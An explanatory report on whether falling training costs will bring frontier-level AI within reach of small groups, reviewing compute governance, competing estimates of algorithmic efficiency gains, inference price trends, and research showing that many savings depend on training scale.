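# Frontier AI within reach of small groups: falling training costs and the oversight of dangerous capabilities

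## What does it mean for frontier AI to come within reach of small groups?

A frontier model is an AI system about as capable as the best of its time. A few companies build nearly all of them, and the largest spend billions of dollars a year on computing. But the cost of reaching any particular level of ability falls every year as chips and training methods improve, so a model that only a giant company can afford to build at first may fit the budget of a much smaller organisation some years later. Small groups here are organisations outside the few largest developers, with at most some tens of people on the project and up to roughly $100 million to spend. Whether they can build such models matters for public safety because much of the oversight of dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems, rests on the assumption that training a capable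 model is large-scale, expensive and visible.

### How developers make a large model

Today's models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts little by little to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, they refine the model by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts (reinforcement learning). The report estimates that building a leading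 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single multiplication or addition. The largest known training run, that of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps public databases on AI computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert such figures into money like this:

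cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 400 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running continuously for five and a half months. At $2 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price, it would cost around $800 million.

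That price covers only the last step, the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that less than a tenth of it went on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data and models that were never released. Final runs also took a minority of the spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, about 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure of the method before committing to a long and costly run.

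The gap between the cost of a final training run and the cost of the experiments behind it matters for small groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to comments from Anthropic collected by Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press accounts cited by Epoch AI. A group with $100 million could have paid for the run but not for the experiments, and it is unclear how many of those it would have needed. Latecomers can read papers, pick up rumours and study what the leading models produce, and they know from the start that such a model can be built. If this saves them much experimenting, final runs should take a larger share of their research computing. MiniMax's share fits that prediction and Z.ai's does not, so the data from three companies are very limited evidence.

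Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes far less computing power for a single user than training the model did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A group that could never train a given model may therefore be able to run it once it has the weights. Companies still use most of their AI chips for inference because they serve so many people.

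### Why governments took hold of the chips

The largest developers have pulled far ahead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers compared, had about 615,000. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

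Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and most of the chips' fast memory comes from three suppliers.

The best-known case for governing AI through computing power, made by Sastry and colleagues, rests on the fact that chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are information. Anyone can copy information at almost no cost, and the copies can't be recalled. A regulator can count chips, their owner can refuse to let someone use them, and a government can block their sale. Large collections of chips sit in buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes.

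The same paper also argues that governments should oversee training, even though most product regulation deals with harmful use, because the use of a model is too hard to see. One copy runs on a small amount of hardware, copies travel over the internet, and thieves may take even the models that a company keeps private. Training was the one stage of a dangerous model's life that had to happen somewhere an inspector could find. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and several governments attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

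Control over chips has never been complete. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Another Epoch AI analysis finds that the top five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at that date, so others had a great deal of capacity. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms, and narrow models that are dangerous at low compute, among the limits of their approach. They advise regulators to leave small-scale computing alone to protect privacy, which is good advice as long as nobody can use it to make anything very dangerous.

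### The worry, step by step

Suppose a large developer trains a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and at first nobody else can afford to do the same. Researchers then find better methods and data, so training a model with the same ability takes less computation each year, several times less by most of the estimates Epoch AI has gathered. Chips also improve, so each dollar buys more operations. A training run that took 100,000 chips comes to need 10,000, and later 1,000. The number of organisations able to pay for it grows from a handful to hundreds, perhaps thousands. The hardware no longer needs a building that stands out in satellite pictures, and a customer can rent it from a cloud company with an order much like anyone else's. An overseer can no longer list every organisation capable of training such a model, let alone watch them all. Eventually, as the same Epoch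 AI essay observes, the novices whom a frontier model could help to make a weapon would have enough computing power to train such a model themselves.

Falling training costs would give small groups dangerous capabilities only under several conditions. Better training methods have to spread beyond the companies that found them, or others have to rediscover them. The savings have to hold for small training runs as well as large ones. The group also needs data and skilled people, which cheaper computation doesn't automatically provide. And the capability has to remain dangerous after defenders have had time to prepare for it.

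People who discuss this worry often run two predictions together. One is that small groups will match the frontier of the day: in 2029 a team of thirty has a model as good as the best of 2029. The other is that small groups will match a fixed level some time after the leaders reached it: in 2029 the team of thirty has a model as good as the best of 2026. (Talk of small groups matching "today's best models" sounds like the first prediction and is really the second, since the level stays where it was on the day of speaking.)

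The first prediction looks weak on present evidence. Large developers can use better methods too, and Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that they will use the savings to build even better models. Falling costs alone do not close the gap between small groups and large developers, and a company whose spending on computing has risen about ninetyfold since 2023 is widening it. Small groups might still catch up if AI capabilities reached a limit, or if leading developers gave their best models away.

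The second prediction requires much less, only that the old level of ability keep getting cheaper to reach. Heim and Pilz give a small example from image recognition: training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A group with $5 could not lead the field in 2021, but it could match the 2017 result. If some level of ability is dangerous in itself, whoever else may be ahead, then cheaper access to it is enough to cause trouble.

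For oversight, it matters whether small groups keep up with the frontier or only follow behind it. If they kept up, a new danger could appear first somewhere nobody was watching. If they only follow, it appears first at a large developer, and everyone else gets some warning. That warning may be short, since Epoch AI judged at the end of 2025 that frontier abilities would probably be widely available within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer.

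### Which groups, and by what route

"Small groups" covers organisations with little in common. Startups have skilled staff and a commercial reason to announce what they build, so they are hard to oversee because of their number and what they release. Universities have the skill and publish freely, but their computing power has grown far more slowly than industry's. Sastry and colleagues give this as one reason many professors have moved to companies.

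Criminal and extremist organisations have the strongest motive for secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says that underground marketplaces sell ready-made tools that lower the skill an attack requires. People who can buy a working tool have little reason to spend millions on training a model. A small state programme, by contrast, may have more than $100 million, and its government decides which rules apply to it. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have produced their own models, Falcon and Allam.

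A group can also get a capable model without training one from scratch. It can download and adapt an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The developer cannot recall such a model, and its safeguards are easier to remove. A group can also steal a model's weights, or distil a stronger model by training its own on the stronger one's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models by distillation with as few as 1,000 examples, starting from an existing model.

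These routes have different implications for the two predictions. Distillation needs a teacher model, so it can help a group follow the frontier but cannot by itself advance it. Theft could bring a small group level with the frontier immediately, even if training costs did not fall. A regulator who looks for very large training runs will miss all three routes, because someone else has already done the expensive training.

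### Where the concern came from

An early version of the argument concerned data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from fewer examples. In their model, a system trained on an amount of data d reaches performance f(d), which always rises with d. A more efficient method works as if the user had more data, so performance becomes f(g(d)), where g(d) is greater than d. Any given level of performance then takes less data, which they called the access effect, and any given amount of data yields better performance, which they called the performance effect.

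The paper tested the common intuition that efficiency would let small firms catch up with large ones and found it only partly correct. A large firm may gain more from the same improvement because it has more customers and products to apply it to. Efficiency can also make misuse easier. Forged video became a problem partly because one system needed as few as 32 frames of a person; a method that needed thousands of hours of footage would have been much less disruptive. But efficiency helps defenders as well. Attackers can use a program that finds software flaws, but so can companies that want to repair them first, so the net effect depends on who gains more and who adopts the tools sooner. Heim and Pilz, working with Nicholas Brown, later applied the same reasoning to money spent on training compute.

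Kembery's Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (posted publicly in December 2024), criticises existing policy for relying on a "Big Compute" picture of AI, in which dangerous models are always huge, costly and easy to trace. Kembery contrasts this with a "Proliferation" picture, whose five elements form the acronym SHADOW. Small models need too little computation to trigger legal duties. Hidden models escape notice because they fall below a reporting threshold, their makers fail to report them, or they are in another country. Augmented models become more capable after training, through clever prompting or cheap fine-tuning. Decentralised processes spread the work over scattered machines, and anyone can download open-weight models.

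Some of this was weakly supported when Kembery wrote it. Akash, the dissertation's main example of a decentralised market for computing power, offered 85 A100 chips, while a middling AI company might own 5,400. The forecast that by 2029 a model equal to the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car assumes a thousandfold fall in cost over five years, and Kembery acknowledged that progress might stall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since found that distillation and decentralised training have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities, but over roughly the same period the five biggest owners of AI chips increased their share of the world's supply.

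## How fast is the computing power needed for a given ability falling?

How soon a small group can afford to repeat an old frontier model depends mostly on how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls. Let g be the factor by which it falls in a year. If the least compute needed to reach some test score was 10²⁵ FLOP one January and 2 × 10²⁴ a year later, then g is 5. At a steady rate, the requirement falls by a factor of gⁿ over n years, so small differences between estimates of g soon produce large differences in the predicted requirement. Researchers have published estimates of 3, 10 and 20, which imply that repeating a training run's result three years later would take 27, 1,000 and 8,000 times less compute, respectively.

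Because g counts arithmetic operations, it leaves out the savings from cheaper chips and from engineers learning to run chips closer to their peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. What g measures is usually called algorithmic progress, which is slightly misleading because better training data also lowers the compute requirement.

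Researchers express the performance effect, the better model that the same compute can buy, as effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

Suppose the largest training run of some year uses 10²⁶ FLOP, g is 3, and the largest runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2020. Two years later the largest run uses 25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Methods are nine times as efficient by then, so this run achieves what would have taken 225 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods. A group that only wants to repeat the original model needs a ninth of 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. (The sum assumes that better methods save the same proportion at every scale, which is untrue of scale-dependent improvements.)

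### Two ways to measure it

Nobody can observe g directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, compares estimating it to measuring productivity, which economists treat as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. AI researchers likewise treat the growth in ability that extra compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. Both estimates also include the effects of anything left out or recorded wrongly.

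Both common methods start from a list of models that gives each model's training compute, score on some measure of ability, and release date.

In one method, the analyst picks a score and keeps each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that did. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. If compute falls tenfold a year along the line, g is 10 for that score. Repeating this for other scores gives a set of slopes, and their median or average gives an overall rate.

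The other method fits a statistical model to all the models on the list, including those that set no record. In its simplest form the model is

ability = k × log₁₀(compute) + m × years + constant

where k is the gain in ability from ten times the compute, and m is the gain in a year at unchanged compute. To hold ability fixed while the years add m, the logarithm of compute has to fall by m/k a year, so g = 10^(m/k). If ten times the compute is worth 10 points and a year of progress is also worth 10, g is 10. But suppose the analyst has overestimated k, and ten times the compute is really worth only 5 points. Then g is 100. Halving k squares g, which is one reason why respectable studies can end up so far apart.

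### The estimates

The most quoted figure dates from 2024, when Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, about 2.7, which people usually round to 3, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. A later calculation with more data widened the range to between 1.5 and 64. The figure is best treated as historical, because it leaves out post-training and its data stop before reasoning models appeared, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

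In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, fitted lines through the record-holders among models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median slope gave a g of 16, while an average weighted towards the score levels Scher trusted most gave almost 60. Scher's forecast for the following year, which also drew on earlier studies, was 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

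As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fortyfold in a year. However, the newer model won in reasoning mode, where it generated so much more text per answer that it cost more to run.

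In February 2026 Ho returned to the subject in an essay for Epoch AI that collected the existing estimates and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Ho's best guess was a g of 10 counting post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. As one supporting example, Ho compares GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, with the company's much later gpt-oss-20b. Both used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a general knowledge test. From the scores of OpenAI's models on that test, Ho estimates a g between 2 and 5.

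The essay covers two other studies from 2025. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 6 a year using their main statistical model, 20 using a variant of it, and 10 using lines fitted through record-holders. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a factor of 3 a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | g | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
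| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6, 20 or 10, by method | 2–50, 7–40 or 2–400 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60; forecast 20 | 2–200 for the forecast |
| Ho, 2026 | Best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

Ho's essay is still the latest estimate of the rate in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject. Official and policy documents use different parts of the range of estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses 3 to 60.

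### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much more the largest training runs achieve with better methods, and measuring it requires guessing what a huge run would have achieved with an earlier year's methods. Catch-up can be faster because latecomers can learn from the leader's example and outputs. For small groups, catch-up is the rate that matters, and Scher set out to measure it.

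The rate depends heavily on how it is measured. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies and models. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 a year. The paper also tracks the smallest training run that reached a fixed low score. In the slightly more than two years after a model first reached that score, the smallest run shrank 50-fold among ten major developers, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year.

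So a single dataset yields one estimate close to the 2024 figure and another close to Scher's highest. The low estimate measures improvement across the field as a whole, while the high one tracks whichever model needed the least computing power at each date. A small group starting today can expect to benefit from the shared improvement but can't count on setting the next record, especially since Mertens and colleagues found that companies' own techniques contributed about as much to the efficiency of small models as shared progress did.

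Post-training is another source of disagreement. According to Ho, early reasoning models brought a gain on some science and mathematics tests equivalent to using roughly ten times the training compute, and the 2024 estimate could not include it. Estimates that do include reasoning models tend to undercount the compute used to train the newest ones, because developers publish little about post-training compute and most databases count only the pre-training run. Scher judged post-training to be under a tenth of total training compute for most models in the dataset, with Grok 4 a clear exception. Reasoning also shifts some compute from training to use, as the Qwen comparison showed, and measures of training compute alone miss it.

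The data are also thin. Developers often keep even their pre-training compute secret, and benchmarks go out of use once most models score near the top, so few models can be compared over a long period. Most of Scher's trend lines ran through only two to eight record-holding models. With so few points, one unusual model can badly distort the slope, and the line for one score level implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Ho gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 5¹²-fold fall, or more than 200 million-fold. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than it needed to, not because methods improved fivefold in a month.

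Lines through record-holders are also prone to overstating the fall, because picking the models that used the least compute tends to pick those whose compute was underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis showed a fall of about 200 times a year, until Scher corrected a couple of wrong entries. Scher later removed the record-holders one at a time as a test, and most of the slopes stayed steep, so outliers probably do not explain the whole result.

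The statistical method also has a weakness, which Whitfill pointed out. The 2025 model by Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is plainly untrue. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute, so k comes out too high and g too low. If the companies with the largest budgets use them carelessly, k comes out too low and g too high. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

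Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer does, and the Chinese company DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as well as one at the 10th. They allow for lasting differences between companies and still find that shared progress multiplies efficiency several times over each year. That answers part of Whitfill's objection, though a company whose methods improve faster than its rivals' would still distort the result.

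Developers can also train later models on questions like those in the benchmark, which makes scores rise faster than usefulness and g come out too high. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, since models that do well on tests tend to do well elsewhere too. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), a study of AI prices, gives some reason to worry more. When it excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly change in quality-adjusted prices shifted by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. This suggests that a benchmark can rank models well and still give a poor estimate of how fast they are improving.

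Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against a high g in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score achievable on six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. They then checked whether a limit fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. It held on four of the six, with errors below 2 per cent, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. If g were 10 on every task, limits fitted to older models should soon have been exceeded. The result suggests that part of the measured progress is specific to certain skills, such as mathematics, on which developers have concentrated. That would matter for dangerous capabilities, since nobody has measured g for help with making a pathogen.

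### How much of it is data?

It is hard to believe that new algorithms account for even a g of 10. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho notes that the two designs are not all that different.

AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of the progress comes from better data. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter the web heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate synthetic data for the tasks they care about. Spending on data fits this account. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

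Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. In an early case described by Ho, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3 per cent of the training compute. But that 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT. Estimates usually count only a model's own training run, so a saving that depends on somebody else's large run is counted as efficiency. Microsoft's Phi models, which Millidge cites as an example of what synthetic data can do, may help explain why Microsoft looks so efficient in the study by Mertens and colleagues.

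*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) rejects the usual reading of the numbers. Byrnes attributes one huge gain to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and another to a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. All other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 total less than a factor of ten by Byrnes's estimate, or about 30 per cent a year. Byrnes considers much of the rest of the 2024 estimate a product of the estimation method, because old inventions that give the most benefit in large training runs looked like new progress as the runs grew.

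Byrnes also doubts the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year. At that rate, they would improve 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes suspects double-counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that its utilisation has dropped from 60 to 40 per cent, and work hard to get it back to 60. The engineers may well count that as a 1.5-fold improvement, but the growth in the company's compute already includes it.

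Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, offers one rough check. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, against about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Only the total is measured, and Byrnes guesses that it might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. On that breakdown, the fall without cheaper hardware is about 100-fold, or a little under 2 times a year, which is well below any of the central estimates in the table. GPT-2 was weak and tiny by current standards, and the rate may be different for larger models.

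Data may not fully explain the fast progress either. Some studies Ho collected tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on a stronger model's outputs, and still found fast progress. Ho's attempt to separate the effect of data from other improvements gave estimates with error bars too wide to be much use.

Which account is right matters in practice for small groups. Anyone can reimplement a published algorithm, but examples written by paid experts belong to the company that bought them, and generating synthetic data requires access to a good model. Scher argues that an estimate of catch-up progress should still include the gains from using stronger models' outputs, since such models will normally exist and followers will normally use them. That is reasonable for a startup with an ordinary account at a large developer, but it overestimates progress for a group that the leading developers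 shut out and that has no strong open-weight model to learn from.

A g of around 3 is therefore a fair estimate for an ordinary competent developer using knowledge common to the whole field. A g near 10 fits the best followers, which have good data and stronger models to learn from. The evidence for 20 or more comes mainly from tracking record-holders. It is too noisy to plan around but still deserves some weight.

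### The price of running a model

Figures for the falling price of AI often measure the price of using a finished model, not the computing power needed to train one. In *The Price of Progress* (2026, revised from a November 2025 paper), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks at the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. To isolate technical progress, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because many companies can host them, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. After these changes, the price fell by a factor of about 3 per year.

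More recent figures are higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. The fall was fastest when a level of performance was new, at a factor of 75 a year, and had slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

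The prices buyers pay have not fallen as fast. Zhu matched 21,000 posted prices to benchmark scores and found that the price of a given level of quality only about halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling altogether, because reasoning models produce more text for each answer. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, which probably explains part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the newest frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

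None of these rates can be used as an estimate of g. A seller's price depends on competition and the seller's target profit, so it can drop suddenly without any change in technology. A developer can also reduce running costs by training a small model for much longer than would otherwise make sense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. In that case, the price to the user falls because the developer spent more on training. Byrnes thinks that most of the technical fall in running costs comes from distilling ever better large models into small ones. A group that has to train its own model benefits from that only if it can use a large model as a teacher.

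## Do these savings reach groups with little computing power?

Most estimates of g come from models built by companies whose training runs grew larger every year. A method that saves the same proportion of compute in every run helps a small group as much as a giant company. But some methods save a far larger proportion in large runs than in small ones, so part of the progress measured across the industry never reaches a group whose runs stay small.

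### How a saving can depend on size

Researchers usually compare training methods by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower loss is better, but it can't fall to zero because text is partly unpredictable. Above that floor, loss falls with training compute C in a regular way:

loss − floor = A × C^(−a)

On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line sloping downwards, and a is its steepness.

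A better method can shift the whole line left without changing its slope. If it halves the compute needed to reach one level of loss, it halves it for every other level, whether the run costs $100 or $100 million. A better method can also make the line steeper, so that it saves a larger share of compute in larger runs. This is a scale-dependent improvement. If the steepness rises from b to a, the factor by which the method reduces the compute needed is proportional to C^(a/b − 1), where C is the compute used with the new method.

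Suppose researchers had found one method in 2017 that saves a larger share of compute on larger models, and nothing since, while the largest training runs kept growing. Anyone who compared this method with the earlier one at the size of each year's largest model would see the savings rise every year, and might report steady progress in algorithms. A university laboratory that adopted the method in 2017 and trained the same size of model every year would have seen the compute it needed fall once, in 2017, and then stay the same.

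### Testing old methods against new ones

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

The researchers started with ablation experiments, which measure what a component contributes by removing it. In a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The modern optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87 compared with its predecessor. A newer way of rescaling signals inside the network also reduced it by a factor of 1.87, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation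 function by 1.17. These effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four newer parts predicts a gain of 3.4, but when the researchers restored all four old parts at once, the difference was only 1.3.

They then trained Transformers at a range of sizes and did the same with LSTMs, which were the leading design for text before 2017. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The fitted curves have slopes of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Replacing the Transformer's smaller parts with older ones hardly changed its slope.

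The other scale-dependent change they identified was the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. They calculated from published formulas that it saves little compute in small runs but cuts the compute needed nearly tenfold in runs of about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the 2025 frontier.

Extending the curves to the large runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 6,930-fold since 2012, or 2.23-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, attribute close to 90 per cent of this, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes. Those changes contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed about 2.6. They conclude that progress for small models has been far slower than people had assumed. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, restates the result for a fixed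 budget in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Between 2017 and 2025, the calculated gain was 155-fold for a run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold for runs that grew with the frontier. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain.

The main weakness is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. As Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but the totals are for runs of up to about 10²³. Over five orders of magnitude, small errors in slope produce very large errors in the total. In a later revision, which lowers the 2023 total to 3,360-fold, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent in each direction. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold,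 even with the curves fixed to the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much firmer than the total itself. It could still be wrong if LSTMs would have scaled better with careful tuning, which hardly anyone has attempted on large runs.

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that the experiments cover six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. The commenter credits one of the missing ones, an optimiser called Muon, with a twofold saving by itself. Many of the commenter's examples come from models released after 2023, when the main comparison ends. Some omissions may strengthen the case that savings depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the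 network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain rose with compute.

### Which inventions need scale?

A team at the University of Chicago reached a similar view by a different method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how the team sorted inventions by whether they appear in models of all sizes or only in large ones, then tested several on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size gave a combined saving of 3.5-fold: layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, which computes part of the Transformer more efficiently. Multi-query attention gave no training saving at that size. It reduces memory use, which was not a serious constraint on the small models of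 2019 but became one as models grew. The team estimated the gain from the Transformer itself at 10- to 50-fold in large runs. The sorting relied partly on reading the literature. The experiment also cannot show how any saving changes with scale, because the team tested only one size of model.

Josephson argues that the most valuable inventions take large amounts of compute to discover and confirm. This is a serious handicap for a group trying to lead the field, but it matters much less to a follower, who can use a method that somebody else has already tested. According to Josephson, the inventions that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which would cost under $6 million at $2 an hour. Meta used 31 million hours, on more powerful chips, for Llama 3.1 405B.

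Groups described as "small" can have very different amounts of compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 35 per cent utilisation, a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP costs less than $2, and one of 10²³ FLOP costs about $160,000. A group with $10 million for its final run could afford roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well beyond the largest scale that Gundlach and colleagues considered. It already gets the full benefit of the Transformer and of the corrected balance between model size and data. Slow progress for small models hurts hobbyists, but a well-funded startup mainly misses future inventions that help only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

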